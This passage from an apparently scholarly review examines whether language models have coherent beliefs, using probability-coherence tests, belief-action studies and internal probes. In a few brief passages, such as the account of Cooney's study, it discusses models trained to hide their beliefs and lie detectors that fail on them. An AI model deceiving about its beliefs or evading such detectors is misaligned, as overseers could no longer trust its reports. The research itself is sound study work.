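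His result is compatible with the benefit that Tak and colleagues found. They compared reasoning with no reasoning, whereas all of Potash's models reasoned, so the first few hundred tokens may have already produced most of the gain. Potash also didn't set how long the models reasoned. A model may reason for longer because it is confused, which could hide a benefit of longer reasoning. And when a hidden-variable problem is described in words, the model has to decide in each conversation what number "usually" stands for. More reasoning makes those decisions agree across conversations only if it leads to the same number every time.

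### A measurement that would settle it

To settle the question, researchers would need to vary reasoning, size and type of question separately on the same test. They could extend Potash's model to distinguish random variation from the effect of wording. For comparison i, wording k and repetition s, let

rᵢₖₛ = μᵢ + wᵢₖ + eᵢₖₛ.

Here μ is the persistent part, w changes with the wording, and e varies between runs of the same prompt. Estimating all three requires running each wording several times. The wordings should also differ more than Potash's did, including in the instruction to suppose that the hidden fact is true.

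Each model would answer with reasoning off and then at several fixed levels of effort. Half the test cases would state the probabilities and half would describe the same situations in words. If reasoning mainly improves arithmetic, μ should fall in the numerical cases and stay about the same in the verbal ones. To isolate the effect of model size, researchers would compare models from one family with the same later training, because that training can change the result by more than 15 points in either direction. They should report the size and direction of the conflicts as well as rates and correlations, since GPT-5.4's total of 110% and a total of 90% need different corrections.

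The test would also need more cases. Potash's intervals for persistent incoherence are up to 0.33 wide, and halving them would take about 330 comparisons, roughly four times as many as he used. He has already published more than 3,000 test cases, and his runs cost between $1 and $70 per model.

If μ were close to zero at high effort in the verbal cases, the averages would be coherent where models now do worst. They would be good candidates for degrees of belief, provided they also predicted the model's answers to new wordings. If μ stayed large, anyone who attributes coherent beliefs to the model would have to explain the persistent conflicts by distortions that differ from case to case.

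## Whether models act on the probabilities they state

On many accounts, a belief guides action. Someone who says there is a 90% chance of rain but leaves home without an umbrella either doesn't mind getting wet or doesn't believe the forecast. If a model's stated probability reports a belief, it should likewise help predict what the model decides. Coherence tests can't check this, because they only compare probabilities with other probabilities.

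### Belief as a guide to decisions

Wilder, a computer scientist, argues in a 2026 essay that the idea of belief gets its content from decisions. He imagines a range of agents. At one end is an agent whose response to one situation gives us no information about its response to another, and it makes no sense to say that this agent has beliefs. At the other end is a perfectly rational agent, whose every choice we could predict from its beliefs and goals. To say that an agent has beliefs, we have to be able to predict its behavior by asking what a roughly rational agent with certain beliefs and goals would do. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a clock is predictable but has no beliefs.

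Wilder thinks we can't avoid using some standard of rationality, although people often fall short of it. Without one, we could explain any behaviour by inventing strange enough beliefs and desires. For example, we could say that a man running away from a bus stop wants to catch the bus and believes that buses chase people. This view is a form of interpretationism that uses decision theory as the standard.

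Savage's theorem, published in 1954, shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose someone can choose between a bet that pays $100 if candidate A wins and one that pays $100 if a spinner stops on red. If they choose the spinner when red covers 70% of the dial but the candidate when red covers 50%, they treat A's chance of winning as between 50% and 70%. We can then adjust the red area until they have no preference. If that happens at 60%, their probability for A is 60%. They don't have to state a number, and we don't need to know how much they value $100, because both bets have the same prize.

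The next step is to find their utilities, the values they place on outcomes. We can set the utility of $100 to 1 and of $0 to 0. If they put the probability that A wins at 0.6 and are indifferent between $40 for certain and $100 if A wins, then $40 has a utility of 0.6.

Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from choices alone, without assuming a spinner with known chances. For his theorem to apply, the person must rank all the options consistently. Their choice between two bets must not depend on outcomes in which both bets pay the same. If they would rather bet on A than on B, they must do so whatever the prize. The method also assumes that a prize is worth the same to them whichever event occurs. For example, a supporter of A who wouldn't enjoy winning $100 if A lost would favour the bet on A more than their belief justifies.

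### Choices that no preferences can explain

One odd choice rarely shows that a model doesn't believe the probability it states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at odds of 2 to 1. With a $1 stake, the bet's expected gain is 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80. But rejecting it makes sense for anyone who would dislike losing $1 more than 1.5 times as much as they would like winning $2.

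Several choices together can rule out every possible set of preferences. Suppose a model treats a patient when it puts the chance of illness at 20% and when it puts it at 80%, but not when it puts it at 50%. Let a be the advantage of treating a patient who is ill, and b the advantage, perhaps negative, of treating one who is healthy. At probability p, the expected advantage of treatment is pa + (1 − p)b. The first two choices imply that 0.2a + 0.8b and 0.8a + 0.2b are both positive. Their average, 0.5a + 0.5b, must then be positive too, so no values of a and b are consistent with withholding treatment at 50%.

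This argument assumes that the model always takes the better option. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, extend it to agents that choose partly at random, as long as they tend to choose better options more often. They allow any utilities that depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. For such an agent to believe the probabilities it states, two conditions must hold:

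- **Sufficiency**: among patients with the same stated probability, the agent's decision must give no further information about who is ill.
- **Monotonicity**: as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better when the patient is ill.

Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of illness and diagnoses 100 of them as ill. If 50 of those 100 are ill, but only 10 of the others are, the stated probability is right on average, since 60 of the 200 are ill. But the model fails the sufficiency test, because its diagnoses help distinguish ill patients from healthy ones even though it gave them all the same probability. It must have used information that the 30% left out.

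Yamin, Tang and colleagues prove that data of this kind can test only these two conditions unless one makes further assumptions about the agent's preferences. Passing both shows only that the data are consistent with a nearly rational agent that believes its stated probabilities, and a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could also pass.

The tests covered four medical tasks. Two used real patient data on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used probability models that a paediatric specialist had built for fever and crying. Each language model stated a probability and, in a separate conversation, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

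The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Every model failed the sufficiency test on every task, but the failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by an average of 5 to 6% for these models, compared with 15% for Llama. The models did better on monotonicity. Of the 16 combinations of model and task, nine clearly met it, six were inconclusive, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

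Rounding could explain some of the sufficiency failures. If a model's degrees of belief are 12% for one patient and 18% for another, it may report both as 15% but diagnose only the second patient as ill. Its decision then contains information that the reported number lacks, even though, for each patient, both come from the same degree of belief. Failing the test shows that the reported number is not a complete statement of the model's belief, but the model might still have a belief that the number roughly reports.

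The same study checked whether the models' probabilities followed the rule of total probability. No model was consistently the most coherent. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, because a forecaster can act consistently on incoherent probabilities.

### Bets against the stated probability

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal instead of leaving their preferences open. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5. Each model gave probabilities for 366 open questions from Metaculus. For each question, a separate prompt gave the model a market price for the same event and $100 to bet with.

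In one version, the prompt told the model to maximise a logarithmic utility, which makes each extra dollar worth less the more money one has. If the model's probability p is higher than the market price m, it should then bet a fraction

(p − m) ÷ (1 − m)

of its money on "yes". With a probability of 55.4% and a price of 45.4%, that is 18.3%, or $18.30. Whatever the size of the bet, it should be on "yes" when p is above m and on "no" when p is below it.

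Each model chose the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually chose the other side. Every model except Gemma bet on the right side each time in a simpler case, where the event was a fair coin toss and the market put heads at 25% or 75%.

A forecaster who starts at 30% and then sees a market price of 45% might reasonably move towards that price, but has no reason to go past it, so they should still bet on "no". Random errors can't fully explain the result either, because a model that bet at random would choose the right side about half the time. The GPT models must have had some systematic tendency to choose the wrong side.

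The prompt may have caused that tendency. The coin-toss prompt included one worked example of a bet on "yes" and one on "no", but the sample Metaculus prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes only a bet on "yes". A model that copied this example, and usually gave probabilities below the market price, would mostly bet on the wrong side. This would also explain why models tended to choose the same side whether the prompt asked them to maximise money or logarithmic utility. Researchers could test this by changing the example to a bet on "no".

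Another possible explanation, based on the role view, is that the probability and the bet came from two characters with different opinions. The betting prompt included an instruction to act as an expert trader, while the forecasting prompt contained only the question. If this explanation is right, the bets should match a probability that the model states while playing the trader.

### Updating on new evidence

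Beliefs should also respond to evidence. Pal and colleagues gave the same models part of a patient's record, such as age and blood glucose, and asked whether the patient would count as diabetic, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also had the model estimate how likely those measurements were in someone with diabetes and in someone without it. From these estimates and the first answer, they used Bayes' theorem to calculate what the second answer should have been. The average squared gap between the calculated and actual answers ranged from 0.06 for Llama to 0.25 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pal and colleagues read these figures as mismatches of about 24 and 50 percentage points, although their abstract puts the largest average difference at 30%. Both can be right, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps. If so, a sizeable minority of Flash's second answers must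 have been nearly the opposite of what its other answers implied.

In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer also predicted the real diagnosis less accurately than the first, even though the model had more information by then. The update that the researchers calculated from the model's other answers was more accurate than the one the model gave directly.

These are first-token probabilities, because the models often refused to write a number. They may reflect a model's best guess rather than its degree of belief, so applying Bayes' theorem to them can give a large error even if the degrees of belief are coherent. The calculation also requires the probability that someone with diabetes would have a particular set of measurements, which even a doctor would struggle to estimate. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, although the model's first answer was still in the conversation and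 may have influenced the second.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient ignores the size of the changes, so a model could score well on it and still fail this test.

### One number behind many decisions

Later studies ask about decisions in several forms, which makes it easier to see where the link between probability and action fails. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, give the example of a university deciding whether to offer a struggling student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The university should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least

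cost of unnecessary action ÷ (cost of unnecessary action + cost of failing to act),

which is 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. If the two costs were reversed, the threshold would be about 91%. A model that puts the probability at 50% should therefore act in the first case and hold back in the second. The probability itself should stay at 50%, because the cost of support doesn't affect whether this student drops out.

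The tests covered six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, none with more than 12 billion parameters, on cases from 20 datasets. Before any extra training, these models often changed their probabilities when the prompt gave the costs. Even with only two actions to choose from, they often chose one that didn't follow from the probability they had just stated.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether one number could account for all of a model's answers about a case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result. For each case, a model answered three questions about probability and made 13 decisions. Some prompts stated a probability above which the model should act, some said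 how bad each mistake would be, and some offered a bet. They matched these so that, for example, a threshold of one third, a missed case that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2 to 1 should all lead to the same choice.

They assumed that each case has a hidden degree of belief z, and that for each decision j

log-odds of acting = αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds of z, with βⱼ above zero.

The last condition requires that a higher degree of belief make action more likely. The researchers estimated z from a model's probability answers and used it to predict the model's decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. Their score was the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5.

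The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. For the most capable models, the formula's predictions stayed accurate when researchers tested it on a form of decision or a subject area they had left out when fitting it. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when a choice was presented as a bet than when the same choice was presented as a threshold or a set of costs. The strongest models largely did not show this effect.

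This is the best evidence so far that capable models act on something like the probabilities they state. But it doesn't show that a stored belief produces all 16 answers. If a model competently assessed a patient afresh each time, its answers would still agree, because they would all depend on the same medical facts. An interpretationist may be content with that, since the prediction succeeds either way.

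In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five times and answer several questions after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions and probabilities generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning than when they followed different pieces about the same case. Facts about the patient can't explain that improvement, so the model seems to form an opinion as it reasons and then use it. This fits Chalmers's suggestion that quasi-beliefs belong to a particular conversation, although answers from different pieces of reasoning were still related. Wilder leaves open whether the believer is the model, the model with certain instructions, or the model with its whole conversation.

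However, agents don't always settle their beliefs by reasoning before they choose an action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 1,004 decisions among four possible moves. The agents typically committed to a move about halfway through their reasoning, and the uncertainty in their reported beliefs fell only slightly around that point, from 0.392 to 0.336 bits. Something other than a change in belief, such as finishing a plan, may have prompted them to commit.

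### Whether models have stable preferences

Inferring beliefs from choices becomes unreliable if the model's preferences change from question to question. Suppose a model is indifferent between a sure reward and a prize worth 100 units that it receives only if A wins. If the sure reward is worth 60 units to the model, its probability for A is 60%. But if the value of the sure reward varies between 48 and 72 units, the inferred probability will vary between 48% and 72% even though the model's belief hasn't changed. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by stating the stakes in most of their prompts, but in ordinary use a model's preferences are usually unknown.

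Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that large models do have coherent preferences. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome, so that a model would usually choose the outcome with the higher utility. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of sets.

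The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average utility of its possible results, even when they had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the weighted average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The preferences therefore had some influence outside the original format but often failed to predict the answer.

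Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar reply in *Incoherent Values?* that utilities are easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. They think the real test is whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. When models compared steps on the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. The researchers then had the models compare every step with 30 fixed alternatives. As the outcome improves, a model should never become less likely to choose it over the same alternative.

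On average, only 59.5% of the ladders passed this test against a given alternative. In *Incoherent Values?*, for example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose ten minutes of happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness was ordinary than when it was mild and low-key.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. A ladder has six upward steps and fails if any one goes the wrong way. If each step had an independent 8% chance of going wrong, only about 61% of ladders would pass. Neighbouring points on a ladder are also close in value, while three random outcomes from a list of 500 are often far apart. Models could therefore have a fairly stable overall order of preference but judge small differences unreliably.

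The ladder test can also be too lenient, because a model that always saved the alligator, however happy the person would be, would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its curves were notably flat. The 10.1% score for GLM-4.5's base model is hard to compare with the others because the test was stricter for that model. The researchers calculated its score from log-probabilities, where a tiny dip can count as a failure, while the other models' scores came from counts of 20 choices, where ties are more likely.

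Small inconsistencies in a model's preferences between similar outcomes don't necessarily undermine inferences about its beliefs. Savage's method compares bets on different events with the same prize, so it requires only that the model prefers the prize to nothing. Comparing a sure reward with a gamble is less reliable because the model's choice depends on exactly how much it values the sure reward and the gamble's prize.

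### What each view predicts

If the wording of the question produces the opinion, a stated probability should predict decisions poorly when the prompt asking for the decision is worded differently from the one asking for the probability, even if the stakes are the same. This prediction fits the weaker models better than the strongest ones. On the role view, probabilities and decisions should agree when they come from the same character, but may diverge otherwise. If models have degrees of belief that they report imperfectly, a single underlying probability for each case should predict decisions across wordings and roles, even where the stated probability differs somewhat from it.

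Researchers could use Savage's spinner to compare these predictions. They would let a model choose between one point if an event happens and one point if a spinner stops on red, and vary the red area to find where the model switches. They would repeat this in several wordings, with the model as a forecaster and as a trader, and collect its stated probabilities under the same conditions.

Suppose a model states 60% in one wording and 70% in another. If its choice switches at 60% in both, the second wording probably distorted the report without changing the belief. If the switching point also moves to 70%, the wording has changed whatever guides the choice. If the switching point moves with no relation to the stated probability, neither is good evidence of a belief. If the stated probability and the switching point agree within each role but differ between the forecaster and the trader, the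 role view would explain the results best. The researchers should also add relevant evidence, such as a new poll, which ought to move the stated probability and the switching point by about the same amount.

Most of the "actions" in these studies, however, are still answers to questions, including choices between imaginary bets. A harder test would use decisions inside a real task. A programming agent could state the probability that its code works, then choose whether to submit the code or spend part of a limited budget on testing it. If the agent is as likely to run the test after stating 95% as after stating 60%, the stated probability isn't affecting its decision as a belief would.

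## Whether a more stable belief can be found inside the model

Some researchers think that a language model's beliefs lie in its internal states and that its answers are poor reports of them. If so, two conflicting answers need not come from conflicting beliefs. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two possible explanations for reports that break the rules of probability. Either the underlying beliefs break them too, or the method of getting the reports distorts the beliefs. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can try to distinguish between these explanations by reading its internal states.

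### How a probe works

A model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations can carry information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so researchers studying how a model processes a statement usually look at the last token's activations.

A probe is a small separate program that receives only these numbers, without the text, and estimates whether the statement is true. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

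p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. To train the probe, researchers run labelled statements through the model, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They then adjust w and b, without changing the language model, until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers often call a "truth direction".

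Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained more complicated probes on five topics and tested them on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated this with LLaMA 30B, an early open model. Their probes classified 69 to 88% of statements correctly on most topics. But on negated scientific facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18%, since it would misclassify every negated statement whose original it had classified correctly. Training on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

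More varied training data might fix this, but Levinstein and Herrmann have a more general objection. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled, and most of these are also widely believed and easy to find in textbooks. A probe could pass the test by detecting any of these properties. Which one it detects matters most for contested opinions. A probe that detects common beliefs might give a confident reading on whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, but that reading could be unrelated to the model's own view.

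Even an accurate probe may not measure the model's degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Similarly, a probe might turn a model's activations into accurate probabilities that the model itself doesn't use.

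*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a practical example of a model having information without a belief. Probes could use a model's activations to identify whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but simple programs could do the same by counting word sequences in the text itself. Since the information was so easy to get from the text, finding it in the activations is weak evidence that the model had formed a view about the author.

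### Using coherence to find beliefs

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by searching for a signal that is coherent. For each yes-no question, they made one text with the answer "yes" and another with the answer "no". The probe gives these texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average of

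(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the right-hand term rewards it for putting one of the two probabilities near zero. The researchers also subtracted the average activations of each kind of text, to stop the probe from detecting only whether a text ended in "yes" or "no".

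Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. The probes' accuracy also varied less across wordings, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the answers. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looked as if the model had a belief that stayed the same while its answers changed, although the wrong answers had little effect on most of the other models.

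However, many features other than truth satisfy the same formula. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can output p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f, where f is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms are 0. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this and showed that it causes problems in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts that contained film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, but many of them detected the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes detected her opinion.

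Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes of this kind on plain statements and their negations. The probes were almost perfectly coherent but only 50 to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers tested, they had learned to detect negation. Their scores in those layers averaged at least 0.97 for statements without negation and at most 0.04 for statements with it. Requiring the probes to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some of the properties they could mistake for truth, but not all. For example, truth in the world of a novel follows the same logic as truth in the real world.

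The formula also pushes probes towards extreme numbers. A probe that gives 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001, however strongly the model holds the belief. At best, such a probe can show which of two answers a model favours, but not how strongly.

### What an internal state needs to count as a belief

In response to these problems, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

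| Requirement | What it demands | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should have true beliefs | Compare them with settled facts, using a proper scoring rule if they are degrees of belief |
| Coherence | Readings obey the rules of probability, survive rewording and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Take readings for related and reworded statements |
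| Uniformity | One method of reading works across subjects | Train a probe on some subjects and test it on others |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief when it produces text | Alter the state and see whether the output changes accordingly |

Uniformity helps to exclude properties that coincide with truth in only one subject. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is partly a practical requirement. A model might represent truth differently in each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers couldn't read them all the same way.

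Use is the hardest criterion to test, because how a belief affects a model's behavior depends on the model's goals. A model whose goal is to deceive needs true beliefs as much as one whose goal is to inform. The test is clearest when the goal is given. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, and it then recommends a newspaper, that is evidence that the model was using the state as a belief.

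Herrmann and Levinstein looked for beliefs in models' internal states partly because they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal them. Later experiments by Smolin and Wilder weaken that reason, because one hidden number predicted many of a capable model's decisions.

### Rewording and negation

A probe that fails on reworded statements may simply be a bad probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the information itself survives by training new probes on each altered set of statements, across ten models. The alterations were typing errors, changed word order, negation and translation. The study reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

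With Llama 3.1 8B and simple statements, both kinds of probe and the first-token probability of "true" started with an AUC of at least 0.96. All three got worse as the altered statements became less like ordinary text. The standardised slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the more complex probe and −0.64 for the first-token probability, so the internal readings were somewhat steadier than the answers. This order may reverse in larger models. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, the complex probe got worse much faster, with a slope of −1.53, whereas first-token probabilities became slightly steadier as models grew.

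Some of this decline may come from a failure to understand the text rather than a change of belief. A person who can't decipher a sentence full of typing errors hasn't stopped believing what it says. This explanation fits translation into French or Spanish less well, because translation caused a large drop even though the model assigned the translated text no lower a probability. However, the automatic translations may have contained mistakes.

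Negation had no effect on the complex probe after retraining. The negated statements therefore still carried information about their truth, and the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found came from applying a probe to a kind of statement it hadn't been trained on. Laubrock similarly found that probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model tested, with or without negation, although several base models' own answers did not reflect this distinction.

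This is good evidence that a model can contain information that its answers don't reflect. But training models into assistants corrected their answers about negated statements, so the gap found there applies more to base models than to chat assistants. The same training worsened judgments of authorship, making the answers less sensitive on average to the difference between human and AI text.

A fixed probe can be far more fragile than the information it is meant to detect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty direction" in models trained on wrong answers. Its AUC fell from at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded ones. Replacing a few words lowered the AUC about as much as translating the questions into another language and back. The reworded questions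 came from a set held out from training, so part of the drop may be due to the different questions rather than the rewording.

Opinions raise a further difficulty, because a statement such as "taxes should be lower" may not be true or false in the way a statement about a city is. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained to choose between true and false often label statements that are neither as one or the other, with high confidence. Probes with a third category did much better.

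### Changed conversations and roles

If a model has a stable belief beneath the roles it plays, a reading of its internal state should not change when the role does. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this mainly on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a linear probe on basic yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and tracked its readings over a conversation. Their margin score was the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the incorrect one, summed over the questions. A negative margin means the readings have reversed.

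The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", when it should give the opposite of its real answers, and showed it a couple of examples. The probe then scored false answers higher than true ones. It might have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which had previously been the true one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, so that a new probe had to identify the true answer with or without those prompts.

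They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another in which the model gradually came to describe itself as a god. The readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the topic of conversation reversed. It made little difference whether Gemma or another model had produced the conversation. In a dialogue between two models that argued for and against their own consciousness, the readings swung back and forth. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect, so strange claims alone don't seem to be enough to reverse the readings.

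Lampinen and colleagues consider these results compatible with the model playing a role suggested by the conversation. The results are a serious problem for anyone who expects to find one fixed opinion beneath the roles, at least on the subject the role concerns. The probe may still detect what counts as a correct answer in the conversation, since opposite day covers only one of the ways that can differ from the truth.

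Methods for detecting beliefs can also be tested on models that deliberately hide them. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to do this and checked their written reasoning to confirm that they held the beliefs. Methods based on activations or token probabilities worked much less well on these models than on models prompted to lie. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had also used written reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

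Asking the model directly is also hard to beat. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science blog that models asked to classify their own statements as truthful or not achieved an average AUC of 0.82, and that the method worked even on lies the models had been trained to tell.

### Whether altering the signal changes the answer

To test whether a model uses an internal representation of truth, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and changed the activations that seemed to represent truth into those that seemed to represent falsity. If this makes the model more likely to answer "false", the activations affect its judgment. But the test is narrow because it covers only one answer in one format, and a belief that Paris is in France should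 also affect the model's advice about which currency to take there.

Lampinen and colleagues found that shifting activations along the same direction could have dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation. The direction therefore isn't a simple control for belief, although a belief can also have different effects when a character's goals change.

Laubrock moved internal states between earlier and later versions of the same model, for each of four models. From about the middle layers onwards, the improvement in answers about negation came from states at the tokens after the statement, where the prompt asks for a judgment. In earlier layers, states at the statement's tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the models. Training had therefore mostly changed how the models used their information about the statement.

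In another experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to a model's training data. This improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its answers about chat messages. On the chat messages, its answers matched those of a probe trained on news. So even an internal signal that affects a model's answers may be a clue that works for one kind of text and misleads for another.

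### A direct comparison with stated probabilities

None of the studies described here tests whether internal readings follow the rules of probability more closely than stated probabilities do. Haller and colleagues compare how stable the two are under rewording, but the AUC only measures whether true statements rank above false ones. A probe that gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6 would have a perfect AUC, but its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

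In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) also tested both probes and the models' own answers, using 21 models. They treated invented claims, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", as true and counted how many true statements the probe or the model then stopped classifying as true. When they put 100 such claims in the prompt, models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had previously accepted. For the probes, however, the researchers changed the labels on the training statements, not the model's input. This tests how much the probe depends on its labels, so the results can't show whether beliefs inside the model are more stable than its answers.

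Li, He and Li's questions to Qwen would suit a proper comparison, because researchers can read Qwen's activations and exactly one of three labels is correct for each text. Researchers would train a probe on other texts, using a proper scoring rule and both affirmed and negated statements. They shouldn't use the formula from Burns and colleagues, because it would build in the coherence they want to measure. For each new text, they would record the probe's reading, the first-token probability and the probability the model writes for "X", "not X" and "Y or Z", then calculate the arbitrage profit for each set of three probabilities.

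The probe would have an unfair advantage because it is trained on correct answers, and training for accuracy also tends to make probabilities more coherent. The researchers should therefore use the same labelled examples to fit a correction to the model's answers. They should also report accuracy, because a probe could be coherent without using any information about the texts.

If the internal readings were accurate and nearly coherent but the corrected answers still conflicted, the conflict would probably arise when the model turns its internal states into answers. Repeating the test in several wordings would show whether the readings also change less with wording than the answers do, and whether they have less incoherence that persists across wordings. If the readings conflicted as much as the answers, the test would not have found a more coherent belief inside the model.

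The researchers would then shift the internal state for X towards "true". If that state works as a belief, the model should give a higher probability to X, a lower one to "not X", and become more willing to bet on X. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models' conflicting decisions can sometimes reflect one hidden quantity, which the model converts to a different scale for each form of question. In that case, the probe's reading should predict all of those decisions once the researchers fit a scale to each form. Finally, they would repeat everything with the model in different roles. Readings that were coherent within each role but differed between roles would favour the role view over a single belief beneath all the roles.

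## Whether answers can be made consistent, and what that would show

Developers can make a model's answers agree with one another by correcting them afterwards or by training the model to give coherent answers. Either method can make the answers more useful, but the agreement may come from the correction or the training, so it does not necessarily reveal what the model believed.

### Adjusting the answers afterwards

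Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects a model's forecasts. Given a question, it writes logically related questions, collects the model's probability for each, and treats these probabilities as a bookmaker's prices. It then calculates where a trader would move the prices to guarantee the largest gain, and uses the new prices to correct the forecast.

For an event and its negation, the new price has a simple form. Suppose the model gives P a probability of a and "not P" a probability of b, which implies 1 − b for P. The trader's guaranteed gain is largest when it is the same whether or not P happens, which gives a new probability p for P:

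p ÷ (1 − p) = √[a ÷ (1 − a) × (1 − b) ÷ b].

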